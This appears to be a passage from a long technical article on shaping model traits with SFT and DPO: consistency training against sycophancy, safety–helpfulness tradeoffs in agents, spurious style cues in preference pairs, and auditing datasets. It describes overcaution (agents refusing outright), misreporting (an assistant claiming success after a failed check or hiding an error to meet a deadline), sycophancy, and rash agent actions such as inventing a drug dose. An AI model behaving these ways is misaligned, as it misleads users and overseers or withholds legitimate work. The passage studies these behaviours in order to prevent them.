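|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Even | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Exaggerated | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Too low throughout | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Follows the user's temper | 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The even model has the right mean and no variation, but it is off by 2 points in every situation. The exaggerated model has the same mean and is off by only 1 point. The even model would still rank higher if we measured only steadiness.

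The average error is a better measure, but it can be the same for different faults. Two differences between average scores distinguish these faults. The first is the response to the stakes, the average for the dose minus the average for the comma. It should be 4. It is 0 for the even model, 6 for the exaggerated one and 4 for the one that is too low throughout. The second is the response to temper, the average for polite users minus the average for rude ones. It should be 0. It is 4 for the last model, whose replies vary as much as the target's but according to the user's temper, which should not affect them.

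The same table therefore measures both properties. A large response to something irrelevant is a failure of consistency, and a response to something relevant that is too small or too large is a failure of nuance. Each cell should contain several rewordings and repeated samples. Rewordings of the same situation aren't independent evidence, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole situations. Four situations are enough for an illustration, but a real test needs far more.

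### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

A developer can also train for consistency directly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, began with multiple-choice questions and made a second version of each in which the user says they favour a particular wrong answer. They compared four ways of teaching a model to disregard the remark. Three of them train on answers:

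- SFT on the model's own clean answers. The model answers the plain question, and training then makes it give that same answer to the version with the remark.
- DPO on the same contrast. The answer to the plain question is the chosen response, and the model's answer to the version with the remark is the rejected one.
- SFT on an older model's answers, here from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The fourth, activation consistency training, trains the model's internal activations on the question with the remark to resemble those on the plain question. It reduced sycophancy about as well as SFT on the model's own answers.

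The test used a different set of questions, taken from MMLU. The table covers the three listed methods and shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested.

| Model | Untrained | SFT, own answers | DPO | SFT, older model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
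| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

SFT on each model's own answers helped all five models, by 9.8 points on average. DPO gained 4.1 points on average. It was the best method for the smallest model but made Gemini 2.5 Flash considerably worse. Neither method changed accuracy on the unmodified questions by more than two points. Imitating GPT-3.5 Turbo cut Gemini's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, which is a strong argument against reusing old training data for a more capable model.

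DPO's uneven results may come from the preference pairs used in training. Its benefit shrank almost steadily as the untrained model's resistance rose, from a gain of 23 points for the model that gave in about half the time to a loss of 13 for the one that gave in 14% of the time. A model that seldom gives in will usually answer both versions of a question the same way, so most of its pairs lack a value gap. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, training on pairs of very similar responses made models refuse less often. Irpan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the most resistant model was also the most capable, so something else about it could be responsible. A developer could test the explanation by training only on pairs in which the two answers differ.

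Consistency training has two limits. It extends a model's existing behaviour to more prompts, so a model that denies errors when asked neutrally would learn to deny them under pressure as well. It could also teach a model to ignore too much, as Irpan and colleagues acknowledge. In their data the user's suggestion was always wrong, so the test can't show how a trained model responds to a user who is right. The expenses assistant should ignore an insult but recalculate when given a new receipt, so its training data should contain both, with the unchanged answer as the target only for the insult.

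### SFT and DPO on reworded instructions

Dong and colleagues also tried to improve reliability by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on about 6,600 new variants of the benchmark's prompts, with responses from Llama-3.3-70B that had passed the program's checks. The share of sets in which the model followed all ten prompts rose from 34.8% to more than 45%. The same number of training steps on a general collection of instructions slightly lowered that share. But the training prompts came from the same originals as the test prompts, so the gain may not extend to new kinds of instruction.

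DPO on the same variants did worse than SFT. Dong and colleagues suspect the rejected responses were the cause, since they came from the same teacher. A response that misses one requirement may satisfy several others, and training against it also penalises the parts it got right. They report the experiment in an appendix and say they can't draw conclusions about best practice from it.

The pairs may have had a simpler problem. When all of the teacher's responses to a prompt passed the checks, the researchers used the longest one as the rejected response. On the original prompts, Llama passed all ten times in 85.6% of cases. Unless the new variants were much harder, most pairs must have consisted of two correct responses, and DPO would mainly have trained the model to be brief. The researchers also used the same learning rate for both methods, whereas developers often use a lower one for DPO.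 The result is therefore weak evidence against using DPO for consistency, but it shows how easily a rule for choosing rejected responses can go wrong.

### Safety and helpfulness in agents

Caution calls for nuance, because an agent should stop and ask when a request is dangerous or lacks a detail, but otherwise carry out the task. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested whether DPO can teach this.

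The study used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user wants a larger dose of metformin for a patient and doesn't say how much. In another, the user wants to free as much disk space as possible. A judge model scores each run separately for safety and helpfulness, both from 0 to 3. Plaut removed every mention of safety from the helpfulness rubric, so that an agent could score well on one measure and badly on the other.

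The training data came from 27 models, which each attempted all 144 tasks, giving 3,888 trajectories. Two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored every trajectory for safety and helpfulness. Two runs on the same task became a preference pair if their scores differed by at least 2 points, which produced between 10,000 and 13,400 pairs for each judge and each quality. Plaut then trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on both in sequence (in each order), and on the average of the two scores. Each run trained on half of the tasks and was tested on the other half. A model trained on one judge's scores was always tested by the other judge, so it couldn't do well just by learning the first judge's quirks.

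Before this training, the models tended to act at the first opportunity. Given the metformin request, Qwen 2.5 7B made up a dose of 1,500 mg and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the dose.

To find out how much of the safety training survived later helpfulness training, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety}(S \text{ then } H) - \text{safety}(H)}{\text{safety}(S) - \text{safety}(H)}$$

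Here $S$ means training on safety and $H$ means training on helpfulness. If a model trained only on safety scored 2.5, one trained only on helpfulness scored 1.0, and one trained on safety and then helpfulness scored 2.26, persistence would be (2.26 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0) = 0.84. The actual average was also 0.84 at both values of beta that Plaut tried, meaning that 84% of the safety gains remained after helpfulness training. Individual models ranged from 64% to about 100%.

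The reverse didn't hold. When safety training came second, only 11% of the helpfulness gains remained at a beta of 0.05 and 4% at 0.1. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* found a similar asymmetry between harmlessness and helpfulness in conversation. Plaut can't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, since the untrained models were already fairly helpful and had less room to improve.

Across all the training runs, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness. A straight line accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Better behaviour was possible, and the data contained it:

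| Typical behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task rashly | 0–1 | 3 |
| Explains what is missing and offers clear options | 3 | 2 |
| Gathers information first, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

No training run produced a strategy that was both safe and helpful, even when the preference pairs rewarded both. The agents became more cautious or less cautious overall, rather than only where the change was appropriate.

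Plaut suggests several possible reasons, including a limitation of DPO and a shortage of data (the combined datasets had only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs). Another may be the pairing rule, which required a gap of 2 points between the averages in a combined pair. Typical scores in the table average 3 for gathering information first, 1.5 to 2 for completing the task rashly, and 1.5 for refusing. These averages differ by at most 1.5, so the rule excluded the two most instructive comparisons, careful action over rash action and careful action over refusal. The remaining rejected runs, with averages of 1 or less, were mostly both unsafe and unsuccessful. A developer who wants a nuanced trait should check that the pairs include a contrast with each way of getting it wrong, since a large gap in total score doesn't ensure this.

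The study has no SFT arm. Filtered SFT on the runs that scored 3 for both qualities would have been a natural comparison, because it shows the model the whole behaviour, including when to stop asking and act. ToolEmu also contains few tasks on which an agent should simply go ahead, so even a perfect score wouldn't prove that an agent avoids unnecessary caution.

### New prompts and varied replies

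A trait isn't usefully consistent if it holds only on prompts like those used in training. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper at EACL, compared six methods on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The starting point was an SFT version of LLaMA-7B. One method generated 16 samples from that model and chose the one a reward model scored highest. Four trained the SFT model further: PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF), DPO, ORPO, and KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. The table gives each method's safety score out of 100, which combines refusing harmful requests with not refusing harmless ones.

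| Method | Familiar prompts | New prompts, first set | New prompts, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 87.4 | 60.3 | 38.6 |
| Best of 16 samples | 90.3 | 63.4 | 41.0 |
| ORPO | 94.0 | 73.1 | 66.5 |
| KTO | 96.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 |
| PPO | 94.9 | 85.7 | 99.5 |
| DPO | 98.2 | 90.5 | 98.2 |

The methods differ by 11 points on familiar prompts and by about 60 points on the second new set. Testing only on familiar prompts would have missed most of the difference.

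However, the figures don't show that DPO generalises better than SFT, because the SFT model was trained only on general instructions, while the other methods also used preference data about safety. Comparing those other methods with each other is fairer, but the result depends on the model. With LLaMA, DPO answered 11% of the harmful requests in the first new set and KTO answered 29%, but with Qwen2, a second model, DPO answered 42% and KTO 17%.

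Janiak and colleagues also measured diversity by sampling 16 replies to each prompt. A combined measure barely differed between methods, but one based on similarity of meaning showed less variety after every kind of preference training except ORPO, which includes an imitation term. Tracking diversity alongside consistency is useful because a model can appear perfectly consistent by giving nearly the same reply to everything. Ideally, repeated replies would differ in wording but show the trait to the same degree.

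### Checking with a second judge

All these measures depend on the judge. Plaut tested each model with the judge it hadn't learned from, and also swapped the two judges and averaged the results so that the conclusion wouldn't depend on which judge was stricter. Judges can differ greatly in strictness. For the untrained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 32B gave an average safety score of 1.39 and GPT-5 mini gave 0.90. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, and a developer should use the same judge to measure any change.

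The value of a second judge depends on the quality being scored. In the study by Janiak and colleagues, the main judge, Llama 3.1 70B, matched people's verdicts 98.4% of the time on whether a reply gave in to a harmful request, 77.6% on factual accuracy and only 63.2% on conciseness, where the verdict had just two options. Agreement between pairs of judge models was at least 97% for safety and between 35% and 65% for conciseness. When judges disagree that much, a measured difference between two trained models may reflect the choice of judge more than the models themselves.

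Two judges can share a bias, such as favouring longer replies, so a developer should first have people score a sample from every cell of the test, including the situations that call for less of the trait. A judge that recognises an emphatic admission but marks down a suitably brief one would score an exaggerating model above a nuanced one.

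## How preference pairs teach style by accident

Malíčková's Socratic coach learned to be brief from its preference pairs more readily than it learned to ask questions. A preference pair records which response was preferred but not why. The DPO loss compares the probabilities of the two whole responses, so training strengthens whatever the chosen responses have more of than the rejected ones.

### Ninety pairs and ten exceptions

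Suppose a developer has 100 preference pairs for the expenses assistant. The chosen reply is more candid than the rejected one in every pair, and longer in 90 of them. This imbalance can easily arise by accident, because admitting something takes a sentence or two more than denying it.

A learner that ignores candour and always picks the longer reply gets 90 pairs right and the other ten wrong. In one of those ten, the chosen reply might be "You're right, I left out the taxi" and the rejected one a long, friendly explanation of why the total is correct.

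The DPO loss would hardly reveal this. Let $w$ be the extra implied reward that the learner gives the longer reply. The average loss is then

$$-0.9 \log \sigma(w) - 0.1 \log \sigma(-w)$$

The loss is lowest at $w = \log 9 \approx 2.2$, where it equals 0.325, less than half its starting value of 0.693. A developer would see the loss fall and ranking accuracy reach 90%, even though the model had learned nothing about candour.

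If the model's internal features identified the more candid reply perfectly, candour would eventually outweigh length, because it predicts all 100 choices. But length is much easier to detect than candour. Suppose the features identify the more candid reply in only 80% of pairs, regardless of length. The loss is then lowest with a weight of 2.2 (log 9) on length and 1.4 (log 4) on candour. Because length has the larger weight, it determines the model's choice whenever the two features favour different replies, so the model still gets all ten exceptions wrong.

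Filtered SFT picks up style more simply, by copying everything in the winning trajectories, including their length, greetings and stock phrases. Because it never uses the losing trajectories, it can't separate what made the winners good from what they merely have in common. But if the winners average 150 words, a model that imitates them well will also average about 150. DPO has no such target, and its loss can keep falling as the model moves past the style of the chosen responses.

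### Length bias in training and in judges

Length is the best-studied case. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which reward models gave longer responses higher scores even when the extra text didn't help, and later work in which GPT-4 as a judge favoured longer answers over shorter ones of similar quality. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO's gradient encourages verbosity whenever the chosen responses are systematically longer.

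Researchers proposed several remedies in 2024. SimPO replaces the total log-probability of a response with the average per token. R-DPO adds a term to the loss that corrects for the difference in length between the two responses, and SamPO computes the reward using the same number of tokens from each response.

*BA-DPO* (2026) reports that DPO still lengthened answers in tests on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences. Its answers were 96 tokens longer than the reference model's at 0.5 billion parameters and 68 tokens longer at 8 billion. R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of that increase but overcorrected, so that the model favoured the shorter response on held-out pairs. SamPO made answers even longer than DPO did. The judge's scores didn't show which method was best, because at 8 billion parameters they rose with answer length, from 4.9 for the reference model to 6.7 for SamPO.

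Judges no longer all err in the same direction. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judge models and found that most preferred longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. All five correctly chose a complete answer over a truncated one. Reward models vary too: *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older one rewarded verbosity, whereas state-of-the-art ones can penalise it. A developer therefore has to measure the bias of the particular judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a simple formula:

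$$\text{length bias} = \text{accuracy when the better answer is longer} - \text{accuracy when it is shorter}$$

For the learner that always picks the longer reply, this is 100% minus 0%, the largest possible bias, despite its overall accuracy of 90%.

Correcting for length alone leaves warmth, formatting and every other feature that separates the responses uncorrected. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing a single bias shifts optimisation pressure elsewhere. A more general remedy has to address features the developer hasn't thought to measure.

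### Why more pairs don't help

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analysed the problem for what they call spurious features, which accompany good responses without making them good. Their theory covers a simplified model that scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. For each pair, let $\Delta\phi$ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. Let $\mu$ be the average of $\Delta\phi$ over all pairs, and let $\Sigma$ be the average of the matrix $\Delta\phi\Delta\phi^\top$.

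The first training step changes each feature's weight in proportion to its average difference. In the example, candour differs by +1 in every pair, while length differs by +1 in 90 pairs and −1 in ten, an average of 0.8. Length therefore starts out gaining weight at four-fifths the rate of candour. As long as the weights remain small, they settle where

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

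Here $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights from the reference model. A spurious feature can end up with a weight in two ways. It may be more common in the chosen responses, as length is here. Or it may vary together with a feature that matters, and then it can take on some of that feature's weight even if its own average difference is zero. The two effects can cancel, as they do in the example if the model recognises candour perfectly, but in general they don't.

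Both effects depend only on the kind of pairs in the dataset, so more pairs from the same source don't remove them. Moya and colleagues confirmed this in a small neural network trained on artificial data. When they reversed the spurious correlation in the test data, accuracy stayed at about 25% no matter how many training pairs they added. A developer with 100,000 pairs in which the candid reply is longer 90% of the time has the same problem as one with 100 such pairs.

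### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose fixing this by adding ties to the training data, without changing the DPO loss function. Ties are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and one response in each pair is randomly labelled as the preferred one. Any preference for longer replies then matches the label only half the time on the ties, which increases the loss there. A preference for candour doesn't increase the loss, because the two replies are equally candid.

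In the example, suppose the developer adds 100 ties, each a pair of equally candid replies of different lengths. If the model's features identify the more candid reply 80% of the time, the best weight on length falls from 2.2 to about 0.7, while the weight on candour falls only from 1.4 to about 1.2. The model now prefers the reply that its features mark as more candid, even when the other is longer, and gets about eight of the ten exceptions right. Its accuracy on the original 100 pairs drops from 90% to 80%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would think the ties had made the model worse.

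Moya and colleagues tested ties on a language model that chose between descriptions of hotels. Only price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but in training, the building's age, the lobby's size and similar details correlated with quality. The table gives accuracy on tests that preserved, removed or reversed that correlation.

| Training | Preserved | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
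| DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| DPO with ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Training with ties did not reduce performance on familiar data here, and it recovered most of the performance lost when the correlation was reversed. The model trained with ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was removed. A model that ignored the irrelevant details should do about equally well on both tests, so either the tests differ in difficulty or the ties overcorrected slightly.

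Some ties are much more useful than others, because training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both responses the same implied reward. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore ran ordinary DPO first. They then ranked the candidate ties by how differently the resulting model rewarded the two responses, and retrained from the start with the top-ranked ones. With 500 ties and the correlation reversed, a one-billion-parameter Llama model reached 92.1% on a hotel task, against 74.6% with ties chosen at random. In a second task, the researchers planted emojis that mostly accompanied safe answers. Selection raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%, but emojis still misled the model in many cases.

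The researchers planted the spurious features in these experiments, so they knew how to build ties. In ordinary conversations, a developer has to guess which features are spurious and rewrite replies to change only those. A judge must then confirm that the two versions are equally candid, and the judge may be biased. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the research, a reader raises this problem, and the respondent concedes that ties can't make a model better than the best available measure of quality. They can still reduce its reliance on cruder signals. If careful human raters decide which replies tie on candour, for instance, training can remove a bias of a cruder judge model but will keep any bias the raters have.

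A dataset may also already contain ties wrongly labelled as preferences. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a model to recall facts from documents, using a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In about two-thirds of the pairs, the model's answer was factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Plain DPO on these pairs didn't improve accuracy.

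Yamamoto and Kawahara swapped chosen and rejected in the style-only pairs, because throwing those pairs out would leave the style difference in the rest. If a share $p$ of the pairs differs in more than style, each swapped pair gets a weight of $p/(1-p)$. With two such pairs and three style-only ones, the weight is 2/3, and the total push on style is 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. This version did improve accuracy. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training and assumes that style differs in the same way in every pair. That could be roughly true when one teacher writes all the chosen replies and one student writes all the rejected ones.

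### Causal DPO and the context of a judgment

A bias can also come from the circumstances in which people judged the responses. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, give the example of Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. Annotators were told to look for helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in the other. The task affected both the prompts people wrote and the responses they preferred, so it is a confounder, a common cause that can create a misleading association between the two.

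The standard correction in statistics is backdoor adjustment. Write $L$ for the recorded preference and $u$ for the confounder. The preference that would result from setting the prompt and responses independently of the confounder is

$$P(L \mid \text{do}(x, y_1, y_2)) = \sum_u P(L \mid x, y_1, y_2, u)\, P(u)$$

Le and colleagues insert each value of the confounder, or a random sample of values, into the prompt and average the DPO loss over the resulting versions. They tested this on the Anthropic data and on Reddit answers, where the confounder was the community, out of 18, that a question came from.

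With three small models, causal DPO ranked 64% to 64.5% of held-out Reddit pairs correctly, compared with 59% to 61% for DPO. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/256, so the test probably used 256 pairs, which would give a sampling error of about three percentage points. When a judge compared the models' replies with the datasets' chosen replies, causal DPO beat DPO in five of six settings, by 0.3 to 2.2 points, and lost the sixth by 0.7 points.

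The algorithm also departs from the formula by taking each pair's label from one context and reusing it in all the others. This trains the model to have the same preference whatever context the prompt names, which makes sense only if the context shouldn't matter.

More importantly for traits, Causal DPO adjusts for the setting of a judgment, whereas length and warmth are properties of the responses. Averaging over communities therefore doesn't remove a difference in length between the two replies in a pair. The method could help a developer who has merged candour scores from two rubrics, or from medical and accounting scenarios with different standards, but it wouldn't fix the 90 pairs in which the candid reply is longer.

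### When the reasoning gives the answer away

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, which gives DPO another difference to learn from. Zhu (2026), in *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite neutral Chinese sentences in the voices of eight fictional characters. The model first planned the style and then wrote the sentence. After SFT, it sometimes planned well but failed to follow the plan, so Zhu used DPO to address this. Zhu generated the rejected responses with the same model but left the character's typical vocabulary out of the prompt.

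With ordinary DPO, the model learned to distinguish chosen from rejected responses by their reasoning, and its sentences did not improve. It ranked every pair correctly by step 60, and the margin between chosen and rejected responses grew from 0.26 to 3.26 by step 220. But the style score, which counts only sentences that keep the original meaning, was 0.610, the same as after SFT, and a separate measure of preserved meaning fell from 0.897 to 0.860.

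Zhu's solution was to copy the chosen response's reasoning into the rejected one. Write $t$ for the shared reasoning and $y$ for the final sentence. The log-probability of each response splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(t, y \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(t \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, t)$$

The first part is identical in both responses, so it cancels in the DPO loss and only the final sentences affect training. Zhu also dropped pairs whose length ratio was outside 0.6 to 1.5, to keep the model from exploiting length. The style score rose to 0.632. The gain is small, the test had only 150 sentences, and ordinary DPO did better for one of the eight characters. Still, perfect ranking without better output is a clear warning sign that others can look for.

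Giving both responses in a pair the same reasoning suits tasks where the plan is already good. When the aim is to train candour, however, the assistant may decide in its reasoning whether to admit an error. If both responses contain the same decision to admit it, DPO teaches the model to carry out that decision but doesn't make the decision more likely. A developer could train the decision separately, using pairs in which the reasoning differs in content but matches in length and style.

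### Reading a dataset from the model's internals

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for unintended lessons in preference data before training on it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They ran it on the chosen and rejected responses in Dolci, the dataset used for Olmo 3, grouped related features, and measured which groups were more active in the chosen responses. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data with DPO and checked whether its outputs had changed as predicted.

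The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes for groups of features across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9), and 58% for changes specific to one kind of prompt. This is strong evidence that DPO amplifies whatever separates preferred responses from rejected ones, although the prompts used in the check also came from Dolci. The method also found pairs that rewarded unwanted behaviour. Some rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did refuse fewer of them. Others rewarded flattery in replies to speculative physics questions, or links to support resources that were almost always invented.

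In a separate experiment, the researchers planted traits deliberately. They rewrote the responses to 5% of prompts in both the SFT and the DPO data to show cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, conflict avoidance or a habit of mentioning goblins. That was enough for the model to acquire each trait, and goblins turned up in half of its outputs on one set of tests. Bhalla and colleagues then tried four ways to block the trait while keeping the data:

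- Inoculation prompting asks for the trait in the training prompt, so that the prompt accounts for it. The request is absent when people use the model.
- Activation steering pushes the model's activations towards the trait during training, which likewise leaves less for the parameters to learn.
- Reward shaping measures the trait in each response and subtracts that score, times a chosen strength, from the implied reward.
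- Token filtering leaves the words that express the trait out of the loss.

All four reduced the planted traits, but token filtering was less reliable for traits that spread across a whole reply, such as cheerfulness.

The methods were less precise with features that occur together. When the researchers targeted bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines or em dashes one at a time, they usually changed the others as well, because most detectors responded to heavy formatting in general. The interventions clearly reduced only one of the four unwanted behaviours that occurred only with particular prompts, the invented links. A developer who tries to subtract warmth from candour pairs could have the same difficulty. If the detector for warmth also responds to apologies, subtracting its score will discourage the admissions too.

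Reward shaping can also strengthen a trait if the developer reverses the sign. Bhalla and colleagues made the model steadily more playful this way, but its general abilities declined roughly in proportion to the strength of the shaping. General sycophancy barely responded to the same method, probably because few pairs in Dolci differed in it, which limits the method even when the detector is good.

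### Auditing pairs before training

A developer can find most of the obvious shortcuts without access to a model's internals. The following checks need only the pairs and a judge:

1. Measure the style of both responses in each pair. Count words, lists, bold text, emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, and measure any written reasoning separately. For each feature, record how often the chosen response has more of it. A figure of 90% for length would identify the problem in the example at once.
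2. Train a style-only classifier. Give a logistic regression these counts and no text, shuffle the order of the responses, and test it on prompts it hasn't seen. Accuracy near 50% means that these features alone don't reveal the winner. Accuracy near 90% means that DPO could do almost as well by learning style. For filtered SFT, the same classifier can try to separate the trajectories that passed the filter from those that didn't.
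3. Vary who wrote the responses. According to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), spurious features are more likely to emerge when the data come from a small number of model pairs than when they come from a larger and more diverse pool. Pairs with one teacher on the chosen side and one student on the other, as in Open Character Training, need particular care.
4. Match length and format. Zhu's limits on the length ratio remove extreme pairs, but the chosen reply could still be 1.4 times as long in every pair that remains, so the direction needs balancing too. In the example, balancing by deletion would leave only 20 of the 100 pairs. Rewriting 40 of the 90 so that the candid reply is the shorter one keeps them all and gives an even split.
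5. Add pairs in which style and substance disagree. For candour, these include a blunt admission over a warm denial, and a brief defence of a correct total over a long, humble apology for it. Ties help with features that are hard to balance, such as warmth.
6. Check the judge on the same contrasts. Compute its length bias, then rewrite some replies in a different style and see whether their candour scores change. People should read the pairs in which the scores change most.

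The responses in a pair can be matched too closely in style. An admission needs some words, and a reply about a wrong drug dose should be longer than one about a misplaced comma, so a classifier that sees only style will often do somewhat better than chance on sound data. The aim is to make style predict the preferred response less well than the trait itself does.

Developers should hold out from training some of the pairs in which style and substance favour different responses. If the model's ranking accuracy rises on the other pairs but stays near zero on the held-out pairs, the model is learning the style, and the developer can stop the run and repair the data.

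## Testing for a preference behind the style

Held-out pairs in which style and substance favour different responses can show that a model has learned a style. They are weaker evidence that it has learned anything more, because the model is still only ranking replies to prompts like those in training. To look for a genuine preference in the functional sense, a developer has to change the style, format and setting, and include tasks that require the model to act as well as talk.

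### Four tests and what a style-only model would do

The table applies four tests to the assistant that got the user's expenses wrong.

| Test | Situation | With a preference for candour | With only a candid style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of style | The operator requires terse, formal replies without apologies | States the error tersely | Drops the admission along with the apology |
| Action | The assistant can edit a report it has already filed | Corrects the report and marks the correction | Apologises but leaves the report as it is, or changes it without a note |
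| Unlike situation | The assistant is writing software, its own check fails, and nobody has complained | Reports the failed check | Reports success in a frank tone |
| Cost | Admitting the error means missing a deadline the assistant was told to meet | Admits the error and misses the deadline | Meets the deadline and keeps quiet |

Each test needs the untrained model as a baseline, since that model may already pass. It also needs a control in which the total is correct, to catch an assistant that gives in to any complaint.

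One way to test for a preference is to see whether the model will give up something it would otherwise choose. Suppose the assistant meets its deadline 95% of the time when a run contains no error. When there is an error, the untrained model misses the deadline to report it in 15% of runs, and the trained model does so in 60%. The increase of 45 percentage points is evidence of a preference for reporting errors, because the model could have used a candid tone and still met the deadline. Varying the importance of the deadline would show how strong the preference is.

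A model can fail the test for reasons unrelated to preference. For instance, it may not notice that a check failed, so a developer should first confirm that it can find the error when asked. A pass is weaker evidence of a preference if the training data contained similar cases.

In the Open Character Training study's trait-choice test, a model picks one of two traits to adopt. This tests choice, but does not require the model to act or to give anything up. Most of the published evidence likewise covers only one or two of the four tests.

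### When a value and a surface feature separate

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a style test that requires no training. A prompt describes 5, 20 or 40 choices that a user has made between two AI tools. In every case, the preferred tool combines the same value with the same surface feature. One user, for example, always prefers a tool that avoids harm and adapts to its users over a tool that repairs past errors and behaves the same way with everyone. The test question swaps the surface features, so the harm-avoiding tool now behaves the same way with everyone. The model must predict which tool the user would choose.

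The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so random answers would score 0.5. Nine models released in 2024 and 2025 averaged 0.30, and all of them scored below 0.5. They did no better with 40 examples than with 5, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. Explicitly telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.25, apparently because the reasoning often focused on the surface features.

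These predictions aren't exactly mistakes, because the value and the feature explain the user's past choices equally well. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked people to predict choices, participants picked the option that matched the value in 91% of 200 trials, but they had been told which value the user held. This result confirms that the options express the intended values, but it doesn't show how people would do if they had to infer the value from the user's choices.

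The benchmark also measures learning from examples in the prompt, while the model's parameters stay fixed, and the model predicts someone else's choice instead of making its own. A score of 0.30 is therefore evidence about which pattern models pick up first from confounded examples, not about what SFT or DPO instils. The hotel experiments by Moya and colleagues come closer to testing the effects of training. In those experiments, a model trained with plain DPO still chose the better hotel more than half the time after the misleading correlation reversed.

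### How stances change during training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through SFT and preference training to find out when their expressed values change. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. Each saved version of a model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%. The drift for a stance is the change in its average probability over a stage of training:

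$$M_s = v_{\text{end}}(s) - v_{\text{start}}(s)$$

SFT changed the models' stances early in training. When the researchers trained Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, neutrality on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised neutrality by only 0.01 and support by 0.15. Each model picked up the stance most common in its data, although nobody had designed either dataset to teach opinions. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

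But a response can count as neutral either by refusing to answer or by discussing both sides. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% discussed both sides. Much of the rise in neutrality may therefore be a habit of declining to answer, which hardly counts as a value.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models further with three preference methods: PPO, DPO and SimPO, which needs no reference model. They used two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and found what they call minimal drift. They attribute this to the lack of a value gap in the pairs. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected responses took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or other aspects of style.

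To test this explanation, they had a large model write a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. One version of the dataset marked the supportive responses as chosen, and the other marked the opposing ones. The table shows the drift in the named stance for Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat. (The rows for common pairs use UltraFeedback and seem to come from the same model.)

| Topic and stance | Preference pairs | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
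|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | Common | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion, support | Support chosen | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, opposition | Opposition chosen | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, support | Common | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration, support | Support chosen | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, opposition | Opposition chosen | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
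| Climate action, support | Common | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
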